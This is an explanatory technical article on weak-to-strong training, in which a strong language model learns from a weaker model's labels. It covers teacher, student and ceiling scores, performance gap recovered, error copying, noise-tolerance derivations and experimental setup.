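# Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels: measuring and interpreting the gap between true-label and weak-label performance

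## Background: the models, the labels and the scores

In weak-to-strong training, a capable model learns a task from a less capable model's labels, some of which are wrong. The capable model still tends to become more accurate than the weaker model, though usually less accurate than if it had been trained on correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced most of the vocabulary for this setting. Measuring the effect requires comparing several scores with similar names, and most misreadings of published figures come from confusing two of them.

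### Labels, losses and fine-tuning

A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "spam" for an email, the best move for a chess position, or yes or no for whether a passage supports a claim. The model predicts a label for each training example, and a loss function computes a number, called the loss, that is higher when the prediction matches the label less well. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the training examples.

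A hard label names a single answer, while a soft label gives a probability for each possible answer, such as 70% yes and 30% no. Soft labels carry more information, because the probabilities of the wrong answers show which mistakes are near misses. For example, a good image classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot" (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*). Keeping only the most probable answer turns a soft label into a hard one, but the discarded probabilities can't be recovered from the hard label. Burns and colleagues used the teacher's probabilities as soft labels for 22 language benchmarks, recast as yes-or-no questions, and the move the teacher rated most likely as the hard label for chess puzzles.

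The kind of label affects how to read a loss. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy,

$$\ell(q, p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the label gives to answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the probability the model gives it. Take a model that predicts "yes" with 90% probability. Its loss is about 0.11 if the hard label is "yes" and 2.30 if the hard label is "no". Against a soft label of 70% yes it is 0.76, and even a model that reproduced the 70% exactly would still have a loss of 0.61. So a loss of 0.61 can mean a perfect match with soft labels or a rather poor match with hard ones, and a reported figure is hard to interpret until one knows which kind the researchers used. Squared error, the common choice when the answer is a number, has no such floor: an exact match gives zero.

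A low loss on the training examples isn't the goal, since a model could reach it by memorising them. As Hinton and colleagues point out, researchers optimise performance on the training data when what they really want is good performance on new data. The quantity that captures this is the expected loss, the average over every example that the same source might produce:

$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f(x), y)\,],$$

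with $x$ the example, $y$ its label and $f(x)$ the model's prediction. Nobody can compute this exactly. Researchers estimate it on a test set, a batch of examples they kept out of training. They often report accuracy as well, the share of test examples on which the model's top answer matches the label. Accuracy improves upwards and loss improves downwards, which is a dull point but matters once people start subtracting one score from another.

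Most of the models in this literature are language models, trained in two stages. In pretraining, which is by far the longer stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on examples of a particular task. For their language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues replaced the layer that outputs next-word predictions with a small one that has two outputs, and trained the model for two passes through the data. Two passes over a modest dataset can't teach a model much about language or the world. The fine-tuned model therefore relies almost entirely on what it learned in pretraining, and the case for weak-to-strong training depends on this.

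### The teacher, the student and the ceiling

An experiment involves three trained models and two sets of labels. The true labels, or ground truth, are the reference answers that the researchers take as correct. ("Take as" because benchmark answers contain mistakes too.)

The weak teacher, which many papers call the weak supervisor, is the less capable model. Burns and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a small pretrained model on true labels. Its predictions on examples it had not trained on are the weak labels. The strong student is a more capable pretrained model that they fine-tuned only on the weak labels. The strong ceiling is a second copy of the same pretrained model, fine-tuned on true labels for comparison.

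"Weak" and "strong" here refer to a model's capacity, not to how well it does the task before fine-tuning. *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on selecting reliable weak labels, defines the terms by the models' initial capacity, measured by size. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the teacher is Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student is Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. Burns and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

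The name "ceiling" is slightly misleading. The ceiling is the result of one training run with one recipe, and another recipe might do better, although Burns and colleagues describe it intuitively as the strong model applying its full capabilities to the task. A student can also beat it for a mathematical reason. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses students that are linear in their labels, meaning that training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the two resulting students. Many such learning rules pull predictions towards zero, so they make errors even on perfect labels. A teacher's mistakes may happen to be in the opposite direction and cancel part of that error.

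### Four scores and two differences

These models yield four scores.

| Whose predictions | Scored against | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | True labels | How good the weak labels are |
| Strong student | True labels | How well the student does the task (as a loss: true-label loss) |
| Strong student | Weak labels | How closely the student matches its teacher (as a loss: weak-label loss) |
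| Strong ceiling | True labels | What the strong model reaches with correct labels |

Suppose the test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hard labels. The teacher gets 70% right, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%. The student gives the same answer as the teacher on 82% of the questions, so its accuracy against the weak labels is 82%.

One difference in these figures is between 82% and 80%. It concerns a single model, the student, marked with two answer keys. In terms of loss it is the difference between

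$$L_{\text{weak}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f(x), g(x))\,] \quad\text{and}\quad L_{\text{true}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f(x), y)\,],$$

where $f$ is the student, $g(x)$ is the teacher's label and $y$ the true one. Fine-tuning pushes down an estimate of the weak-label loss, and the true-label loss is what anybody who uses the model cares about. The two need not improve together. In some of Burns and colleagues' runs the student's accuracy against true labels rose at first and then fell, well before the end of a single pass through the weakly labelled data.

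The performance gap is ceiling performance minus teacher performance, here 90% minus 70%, or 20 percentage points. It compares the ceiling model and the teacher on the true labels and doesn't depend on the student's score. The gap is how much the student could improve on its teacher, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of that improvement the student achieves.

The two gaps are easy to confuse because "weak-label performance" can mean performance *measured against* weak labels or performance *after training on* them. In this experiment, "the difference between true-label and weak-label performance" could correctly describe either the 2 points between the student's own two scores or the 10 points by which the student falls short of the ceiling. Readers can tell most such figures apart by checking which model made the predictions and which labels the researchers scored them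 against.

A few more terms follow from the same four scores. The gain is the teacher's true-label loss minus the student's, so it is positive when the student has improved on its teacher. Li and Cai write it for squared error as

$$G = \|g - f^*\|^2 - \|s - f^*\|^2,$$

with $g$ the teacher, $s$ the student and $f^*$ the truth (the double bars stand for the root of the average squared difference). The truth appears in both terms, so a positive gain is always a statement about true labels. Li and Cai also keep it apart from the question of whether the student reaches the "clean-label student", their name for the ceiling. A student can beat its teacher handsomely and still be far below the ceiling, and where the ceiling itself is poor, a student can match it without beating the teacher.

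Agreement is the share of test examples on which student and teacher give the same answer, which is 82% in the invented example. Misfit is the student's loss on the weak labels after training, used to measure how far the student departs from its teacher. Error copying is the harmful part of agreement, where the student repeats the teacher's wrong answers. In the example, the teacher is wrong on 300 questions. The student repeats 160 of those errors, corrects the other 140, and gets 40 questions wrong that the teacher had right.

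### Why train a strong model on worse labels

Researchers train models on weak labels, even when true labels exist, to prepare for tasks where true labels will be missing. Developers steer current language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when a model writes a million lines of complicated code and no human reviewer can tell whether it is safe to run. The human labels would then be weak labels, because they come from a supervisor less capable than the model.

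Nobody can yet run that experiment directly, so Burns and colleagues replaced the humans with a small model. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (OpenAI, 2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, posed the question as "can small models supervise large models?" This setup works with any pair of models and any task, and it gives quick results because it needs no human labellers. Most importantly, researchers can choose tasks for which they have true labels, withhold those labels from the student and then use them to score its answers. In the conference version of the paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) note that they would lose this last advantage in the situation they ultimately care about. The small model's resemblance to a human supervisor also has limits.

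Training on weak labels rewards the student for matching its teacher, errors included, and a strong model has ample capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues say that with unlimited data and plain training on these labels, the student should imitate its teacher perfectly and so not improve on it. But the student might still do better than its teacher because of what it learned in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of its existing abilities is wanted, and labels that are right most of the time may be enough for that. Drawing out an ability the model already has is usually called elicitation.

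Burns and colleagues' experiments partly support the hopeful argument. When they fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, a much earlier and smaller model, the student typically recovered around half of the performance gap on the language benchmarks. In reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, the student usually recovered only about a tenth. This is discouraging because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train chatbots.

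Singh, in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, reports that researchers still have no proven method for keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions once the systems are more capable than their supervisors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the same setup of weak teacher and strong student, for the same reason, but as a research problem for AI agents. Anthropic chose the problem partly because it has a single objective measure of success, so the research depends heavily on that measure being right.

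Another, more everyday motive is that expert labels are expensive. Li and Cai list substitutes that people already use, including smaller models, heuristic rules and language models acting as judges. Anyone who trains a model on such labels is relying on a weak teacher, even if they don't have superhuman AI in mind.

### Earlier work on noisy labels and on teachers

Researchers have long studied learning from wrong labels. In the simplest case, every label has the same chance of being flipped, whatever the example. These errors have no pattern to learn, and with enough data they largely average out. A weak teacher's errors, by contrast, depend on the example. A small model might label every sarcastic film review positive, and a student can learn that rule as easily as the correct one. For this reason, Burns and colleagues consider weak labels a much harder case than uniform noise.

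Researchers have also long trained one model on another's outputs, but for most of that time the teacher was the better model. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) credits Bucilua and colleagues with pioneering work in 2006 that compressed a collection of neural networks into a single one. Hinton and colleagues developed the idea under the name of distillation. In one of their experiments, on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller one was also trained to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. For speech recognition, they reported something close to a PGR. A single model classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, an ensemble of ten reached 61.1%, and a single model distilled from the ensemble reached 60.8%, which is more than 80% of the improvement. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker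 teacher, and the aim is for the student to exceed the teacher's score rather than approach it.

Students had also outperformed their teachers before 2023. Furlanello and colleagues trained students of the same size and design as their teachers, and the students consistently made fewer errors on held-out data. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, made the student larger than the teacher. The teacher labelled images from a collection of 300 million, and each student became the teacher for the next round. After three rounds, the final model classified 88.4% of the ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier model of the same family.

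In both projects, however, the student saw true labels too. The loss that Xie and colleagues minimised has two parts,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, f(x_i)) \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\tilde{y}_j, f(\tilde{x}_j)),$$

an average over $n$ images with true labels $y_i$ and another over $m$ images with the teacher's labels $\tilde{y}_j$. Weak-to-strong training drops the first part, so nothing in the loss corrects the student when the teacher is wrong. Burns and colleagues point to one further difference: the earlier students started from random parameters, while theirs start from pretraining. Whatever a weak-to-strong student adds to its labels has to come from there, or from the way that training filters out some of the teacher's errors and lets others through.

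## How the score against weak labels relates to the score against true labels

Anyone with access to the teacher can score a student against weak labels, because the teacher can label any number of test examples. How well the student's true accuracy can be estimated from that score depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. The estimate is easier when those mistakes are random.

### Random errors

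Suppose someone takes correct yes-or-no labels and flips each one with the same probability $\eta$, whatever the example. A model has error rate $R$ on the true labels, meaning that it gets a share $R$ of the examples wrong. It disagrees with a noisy label in two situations. Either the model is wrong and the label is intact, which has probability $R(1-\eta)$, or the model is right and the label has flipped, which has probability $(1-R)\eta$. Its error rate against the noisy labels is the sum:

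$$R_{\text{weak}} = R(1-\eta) + (1-R)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)R.$$

With $\eta = 0.3$ and $R = 0.1$, the model disagrees with the weak labels on 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34 of examples. It is right on 90% of examples, and most of the disagreements occur where the weak label is wrong.

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) derives this relation for a learner choosing one rule from a finite list. Its example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of past searches, a few of which missed a hidden stash. Given enough searches, the official can pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest results. This works because $R_{\text{weak}}$ increases linearly with $R$ when $\eta$ is below one half, so both scores rank any set of models in the same order. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the order reverses. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*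 (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) proves for classifiers in general that, under random flips with $\eta$ below one half, the classifier with the lowest true error also has the lowest error on the noisy labels.

The noise shrinks the measured differences between models. At $\eta = 0.3$ the slope of the line is 0.4, so true error rates of 10% and 20% are measured as 34% and 38%. Angluin and Laird's learner therefore needs more and more examples as $\eta$ approaches one half. If two models answer the same test questions, a difference 0.4 times as large takes roughly six times as many questions to detect, because chance fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the number of questions. Someone who knows $\eta$ can recover the true error without any true labels by inverting the formula to get $R = (R_{\text{weak}} - \eta)/(1-2\eta)$.

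None of this carries over to cross-entropy. Suppose model A is right on 98% of examples and always 98% confident, while model B is right on 90% and always 70% confident. Against true labels, A has an average cross-entropy of 0.10 and B has 0.44. With 30% of the labels flipped at random, A's loss rises to 1.22 and B's to 0.64. A is the better model, but its loss is now almost twice B's because each confident, correct answer adds a large penalty when its label is flipped.

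Error rates follow a straight line because, for any prediction, the error counted against "yes" and the error counted against "no" add up to 1, so flipping a label turns an error of 0 into 1 and the reverse. The two cross-entropies have no fixed sum, and their total grows with the model's confidence. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, prove that the error rate and a few related smooth losses tolerate uniform flips. None of the standard convex losses, including cross-entropy, meets the condition their proof requires. So even under random noise, agreement with the weak labels is a safer way to rank students than weak-label cross-entropy.

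### Errors that depend on the example

Manwani and Sastry also let the flip probability vary with the example $x$, which gives

$$R_{\text{weak}} = \mathbb{E}[\eta(x)] + \mathbb{E}\big[(1-2\eta(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the model $f$ is wrong on $x$ and 0 if it is right. The first term is the same for every model. In the second, each of the model's mistakes counts with weight $1-2\eta(x)$, so a mistake costs little where the labels are unreliable.

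This difference in weights can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. In their example with 16 data points, one classifier gets two points wrong and another gets four wrong, with one mistake in common. The worse classifier's other three mistakes are on points whose labels flip 40% of the time, so each has a weight of 0.2, for a total of 0.6. The better classifier's other mistake is on a point with a flip probability of 12.5%, which has a weight of 0.75. The classifier with twice as many true errors therefore gets the better score on noisy labels.

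A weak teacher with fixed parameters gives the same top answer each time it sees the same example, so $\eta(x)$ is 0 wherever the teacher is right and 1 wherever it is wrong. This violates Manwani and Sastry's assumption, which they call reasonable, that $\eta(x)$ is below one half everywhere. Where the teacher is wrong, the weight is $-1$, and a student *improves* its weak-label score by making the same mistake.

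### Counting right and wrong answers

When the flip probability can only be 0 or 1, counting is enough. Let $a$ be the teacher's accuracy. Let $p$ be the student's rate of agreement with the teacher on examples where the teacher is right, and $q$ the rate where the teacher is wrong, so that $q$ measures error copying. (These have nothing to do with the $p_k$ and $q_k$ in the formula for cross-entropy.)

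A teacher answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 700 right, so $a = 0.70$. A new student has $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.60$.

| | Teacher right (700) | Teacher wrong (300) |
|---|---|---|
| **Student agrees** | 665, both right | 180, both wrong |
| **Student disagrees** | 35 new errors | 120 corrections |

With only two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong teacher must be right. The student's correct answers are therefore the 665 and the 120, and its agreements are the 665 and the 180:

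$$\text{student accuracy} = ap + (1-a)(1-q) = 0.665 + 0.120 = 78.5\%,$$

$$\text{agreement} = ap + (1-a)q = 0.665 + 0.180 = 84.5\%.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = (1-a)(1-2q),$$

which is $-6$ points here. The sign depends only on whether the student copies more than half of its teacher's errors. If it copies fewer than half, it matches the truth better than it matches the labels it trained on. Burns and colleagues saw this in a handful of settings, after they added a term to the loss that rewards confident predictions.

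In terms of error rates, the gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's. The student gains its 120 corrections and loses its 35 new errors, for a net gain of 85 questions, or 8.5 points. Since disagreement is the sum of corrections and new errors, the gain is also

$$\text{gain} = \text{disagreement} - 2a(1-p) = 15.5\% - 7\% = 8.5\%.$$

Measuring the disagreement doesn't require true labels, but counting the new errors, which make up a share $a(1-p)$ of the test set, does. Li and Cai obtain a relation of the same form for squared error, with an observable quantity minus twice a term that involves the unknown truth.

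On a yes-or-no task, a student's accuracy can't exceed its teacher's by more than the share of questions on which they disagree. This follows from the identity because the number of new errors can't be negative. If somebody reports 70% accuracy for the teacher, 90% for the student and 85% agreement between them on the same test set, at least one of those figures is wrong, since 15 points of disagreement can't produce a 20-point gain.

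Readers can also work backwards from published figures. Adding and subtracting the two formulas gives

$$p = \frac{\text{accuracy} + \text{agreement} - (1-a)}{2a}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement}}{1-a}\right).$$

So if a paper reports teacher accuracy, student accuracy and agreement, readers can calculate how many errors the student copied. In the running example, this calculation recovers 0.95 and 0.60.

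The same $p$ and $q$ can produce a gain with one teacher and a loss with another. Suppose the teacher is right 90% of the time and the student still has $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.60$. Out of 1,000 questions, the student now corrects 40 errors and adds 45, so it scores half a percentage point below its teacher. A better teacher leaves the student fewer errors to correct and more right answers to get wrong. A high correction rate on the teacher's mistakes is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless we also know the rate of new errors.

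With more than two possible answers, as in chess, the student can reject the teacher's wrong move and pick another wrong one. The formula for agreement still holds, but the formulas for accuracy and gain then give upper limits. All three formulas hold exactly for Burns and colleagues' yes-or-no language benchmarks.

### A closer fit can mean a worse model

Training on weak labels raises agreement. A rise in $p$ raises both agreement and true accuracy, but a rise in $q$ raises agreement and lowers true accuracy by the same amount. The table below shows an invented training run with the same teacher, with the running example in the second row.

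| Stage | $p$ | $q$ | Agreement | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Partway | 0.95 | 0.60 | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Later | 0.97 | 0.80 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Exact copy of the teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100.0% | 70.0% |

Between the second row and the third, the student's score against the weak labels rises by more than 7 points, so someone watching only that score would keep training. But the student's true accuracy falls by 4.6 points, because it reproduces 14 more of the teacher's right answers and 60 more of its wrong ones.

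A perfect student would have $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, and would agree with this teacher on 70% of the questions. But 70% agreement doesn't show that a student is perfect, because a student that copied all 300 of the teacher's errors and only 400 of its 700 right answers would have the same agreement and a true accuracy of 40%.

The same thing happens in real runs. On their language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues compared two ways of deciding when to stop training. In their main experiments, they stopped at the best accuracy on held-out weak labels, which is legitimate. They also tried stopping at the best accuracy on true labels, which is cheating because it uses the withheld labels. The cheating version recovered about 10 percentage points more of the performance gap. They acknowledge that part of that difference may be luck, since the highest of many noisy test scores tends to be an overestimate.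 Still, the version of the student with the best weak-label score often wasn't the best one.

### Why a perfect fit gives back the teacher

The last row of the table is where training would end if nothing got in its way. To see why, take a single example. The teacher's soft label gives "yes" a probability $g$ and the student gives it a probability $f$. The cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$-g\ln f - (1-g)\ln(1-f) = \underbrace{-g\ln g - (1-g)\ln(1-g)}_{\text{the teacher's own uncertainty}} + \underbrace{g\ln\frac{g}{f} + (1-g)\ln\frac{1-g}{1-f}}_{\text{distance from student to teacher}}.$$

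The student can't change the first part, which is the lowest possible loss and equals 0.61 for a label of 70% yes. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $f = g$. A student that assigns 90% to yes where the teacher assigns 70% has a loss of 0.76, of which 0.15 is divergence. It can remove that 0.15 only by moving to 70%, even if the correct answer is a definite yes, because the formula doesn't include the true label.

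With unlimited data, the average training loss becomes the expected loss over all examples. A student that can represent any function, trained until the loss stops falling, will then match the teacher on every example. In that case $p$ and $q$ are both 1, the gain is zero and the student recovers none of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues' prediction of perfect imitation relies on this argument, which requires unlimited data, unlimited student capacity and training to convergence. With hard labels, the student also gives the teacher's answer on every example, but its confidence in that answer approaches 100%.

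By the same argument, random flips have the opposite outcome. If the label on each copy of an example is flipped independently with probability 0.3, then on average 70% of the copies have the correct label. An unrestricted student learns to give the correct answer 70% probability, so its top answer is right on every example.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a related result that also covers imperfect fits to a teacher. Let $M$ be the average KL divergence from student to teacher, and measure the true-label losses as KL divergences too. Then

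$$\big|L_{\text{true}}(\text{student}) - L_{\text{true}}(\text{teacher})\big| \le C\sqrt{M},$$

with $C$ a positive constant. The smaller the misfit, the closer the student's true-label loss must be to its teacher's. Training minimises $M$ and thereby tightens the limit on how much the student can improve, which Yao and colleagues describe as a paradox. The limit is the same in both directions, however. A large misfit leaves room for a student much better than its teacher and equally for one much worse.

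### What keeps the student from a perfect fit

Students outperform their teachers in practice, so at least one condition of the argument must fail. The student may train on too little data or for too short a time to match the teacher everywhere, or the teacher's errors may be hard for it to represent.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, isolate the effect of training time. Their student is an infinitely wide network that trains on the teacher's outputs over the whole population of examples, with squared error as the loss, so neither data nor capacity holds it back. They write the teacher's function as a sum of fixed patterns $e_i$ in amounts $g_i$. After training for a time $t$, the student is

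$$f_t(x) = \sum_i \left(1 - e^{-\psi_i t}\right) g_i\, e_i(x).$$

The number $\psi_i$ sets how fast the student learns pattern $i$. At time zero the student has learned nothing, and after infinite time it has learned every pattern fully and is identical to the teacher, consistent with the general argument. In between, it has learned most of the fast patterns and little of the slow ones. If the truth consists of fast patterns and much of the teacher's error lies in slow ones, a student that stops training at the right time outperforms its teacher.

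The best stopping time can reduce the student's error to roughly the square of the teacher's, on a scale where predicting zero everywhere has an error of 1. A teacher's error of 0.01 would become a student's error on the order of 0.0001. Oliveira and Paquette also show that no stopping time can do better than the square. These results come from approximate formulas that closely match their simulations. The full improvement holds for targets whose patterns all share one level of complexity. When the target mixes several levels, each may need a different stopping time, and the improvement can be smaller.

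Early stopping matters so much in this model because the training data is unlimited. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) points out that early stopping isn't strictly necessary with a finite training set. A student can reproduce every weak label it trained on and still have either a low or a high error on new examples, because those labels don't determine its predictions elsewhere. A gain over the teacher is ruled out only if the student also reproduces the teacher's predictions on new examples.

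Another way to constrain the student is to penalize large parameters. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study ridge regression, which fits a linear model with such a penalty. They prove that if the teacher fitted some noise because its penalty was too light, a student with a suitable penalty can compensate and reach a lower test error than the teacher.

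Whether the student can easily represent the teacher's errors is the most important condition for interpreting experiments, because it depends on the particular teacher and student. Burns and colleagues tested it directly on science questions. They took the internal features that a language model computes for each question, and trained a simple linear classifier on the first few features as the teacher. The student was a linear classifier on all of the features, so it could reproduce the teacher by ignoring the rest. It hardly improved on the teacher. They then replaced the teacher's labels with true labels, flipped at random until they were as inaccurate as the teacher's. A student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

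In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The student's accuracy was close to what the teacher's had been before the flips. The student had learned the teacher's systematic errors but not the random ones, so the accuracy of a set of weak labels is a poor guide to what a student will learn from them.

Language models fall between these extremes. Burns and colleagues' larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than the smaller ones did, even though larger models have more capacity to copy them. Capacity therefore seems to matter less than how naturally the errors fit the student's existing representation of the task.

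To test what happens when the teacher's labels are trivial to copy, they added the teacher's label to the end of every prompt, as "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect". The average PGR under plain training fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. They expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, so such models could copy a human supervisor's mistakes almost as easily.

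## Setting up the teacher, the student and the ceiling

How much a student improves on its teacher depends on the models, the data, the training and the kind of errors in the labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, the student and the ceiling should differ only in the labels they are trained on.

1. Set aside a test set with true labels, and split the remaining examples into two halves. Keep related examples, such as those that share a question or a passage, in the same part.
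2. Fine-tune the weak teacher on the first half with true labels.
3. Have the teacher label the second half.
4. Fine-tune the strong student on these weak labels, holding some of them back to decide when to stop.
5. For the ceiling, fine-tune a fresh copy of the student's pretrained model on the second half with true labels.
6. Score all three models on the test set against the true labels.
7. Save the teacher's prediction for every test example, because nobody can work out agreement or error copying from three accuracies.

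EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, describes its data as four separate parts: one to train the teacher, one to train the student, one to decide when to stop training the student, and one for testing. The teacher's training data and the test data have true labels, and the other two parts have labels from the teacher.

### The published settings

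Burns and colleagues used a slightly different recipe for each of their three kinds of task. The batch size in the table is the number of examples a model processes between parameter updates.

| | Language benchmarks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Half of each dataset for the teacher, half for the student | 50,000 puzzles for the teacher, another 50,000 for the student | Half of the human comparisons for each |
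| Weak labels | Soft | Hard | Soft |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Reported checkpoint | Best on held-out weak labels | Last | Last |

The 22 language datasets needed the most preparation. Many consist of multiple-choice questions, which Burns and colleagues split into yes-or-no questions of the form "is this the right answer?". A question with four options would give one "yes" and three "no"s, and a model that always said "no" would score 75%. They therefore kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each question. Where one class still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped examples from that class. They balanced the test sets too, so guessing scores 50% on every dataset, which leaves the range from 50% to 100% for measuring the gap between teacher and ceiling.

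Because of this conversion, the split also has to keep all examples made from the same question in the same half. Suppose the teacher learns from the first half that "cancer" is the right answer to a question, and the second half includes an example with the same question and the answer "diabetes". The teacher can then label that example correctly without being good at biology.

Later work has largely kept these settings. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) took at most 20,000 examples from each dataset, split them in half and trained for two passes with a batch size of 32 on soft labels. EleutherAI trained for three passes and used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

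### A pair of models with a gap between them

The experiment can't measure anything unless the ceiling is clearly better than the teacher. On four of EleutherAI's 25 datasets, all three models scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and EleutherAI left them out of its other results. The plotting code that Burns and colleagues released computes a PGR only for pairs in which the ceiling beats the teacher.

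Wen and colleagues say they chose their models because the strong one substantially outperformed the weak one, the weak one did better than chance, and a fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the teacher. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Lang and colleagues' ceiling scored 93.4%. A GPT-2 teacher scored 64.7%, leaving a gap of 28.7 percentage points, and a teacher with 1.8 billion parameters scored 83.8%, leaving 9.6. Because the second gap is about a third the size of the first, a one-point error in any of the scores distorts the second measurement about three times as much. According to the notes to the released code, it gives results qualitatively similar to the paper's when users choose models of very different sizes and repeat the runs with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training.

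### Labels, fine-tuning and the amount of data

The choice between hard and soft labels affects only the student's score. The teacher's accuracy depends on its top answers alone, and the ceiling doesn't depend on the weak labels. The extra information in soft labels helps if the teacher's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. Burns and colleagues found that their teachers were typically well calibrated. In chess, the model has to write out a move rather than choose between two classes, so hard labels are the natural choice.

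Researchers can also replace fine-tuning with a linear probe, which trains only a linear classifier on the unchanged model's features. This is much faster, and Burns and colleagues used it to try out ideas before doing full fine-tuning runs. It also lowers the ceiling. With true labels, probes averaged 72% on a subset of their language tasks and fine-tuned models averaged 82%. A fine-tuned student compared with a probe ceiling could therefore look very good just because fine-tuning is the better method, so the student and the ceiling should always be trained the same way.

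Conclusions from probes may not carry over to fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues used probes for the teacher, student and ceiling, and saw the same broad trends as with fine-tuning. EleutherAI trained probes on a fine-tuned teacher's labels and compared them with a fine-tuned student. The probes did poorly on many datasets but occasionally beat the fine-tuned student. Probes seem good enough for a first look at a method, but I'd want the fine-tuned result before relying on a particular figure.

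More true labels usually raise the ceiling. With more weak labels, the student learns more about the task but also copies its teacher more closely. A PGR measured with 10,000 weak labels may therefore not hold with a million.

### What the ceiling should share with the student

The cleanest comparison trains the ceiling model on the same examples as the student, for the same number of passes, and changes only the labels. OpenAI's original script, which Tencent Cloud reproduces in part, trains the ceiling with true labels on the second half of the data, which the student also uses. A newer script in the released code trains each model once on true labels and uses the result both as a teacher for larger models and as a ceiling. This saves a lot of compute, but the ceiling and the student learn from different halves of the data. Because the halves are random and equal in size, this adds some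 noise without favouring either model.

A ceiling trained on both halves of the data would have twice as many examples as the student, so the student's measured shortfall would reflect both its weak labels and its smaller training set. Someone deciding whether to buy expert labels might want that comparison, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weak labels.

The ceiling should also get any extra training that the student gets. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the conversation text, without the human ratings. This step also improved models trained on true labels, so they included it in the ceiling's training. PGR still rose by about 10–20% against this higher ceiling, which makes the result more convincing.

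In one comparison on SciQ, Lang and colleagues added a second task to the student's training, predicting whether the model knows the answer to questions from another dataset. This task used that dataset's true labels. The student's accuracy rose from 88.1% to 90.0%, and its PGR rose from 45% to 64%, measured against the same ceiling of 93.4%. If the extra task had also raised the ceiling by 1.9 points, the PGR would have been about 54%. About half of the apparent improvement in PGR therefore depends on the assumption that the extra task would not have raised the ceiling.

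### Baselines without fine-tuning

A student can beat its teacher and still be worse than the strong model was before training on the weak labels. Researchers can check for this by measuring the strong model's zero-shot score, which is its accuracy when a prompt describes the task but gives no solved examples. Suppose the teacher scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, so the PGR is 50%. If the strong model already scored 83% zero-shot, training on the weak labels lowered its accuracy by 3 points, and the PGR would not show this.

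The pretraining data of the GPT-4 family included chess games by reasonably strong players, written as lists of moves. Burns and colleagues presented each chess puzzle in the same format, so the pretrained models could attempt it by continuing the game. After training on labels from much weaker teachers, some students did worse than the same model had done zero-shot.

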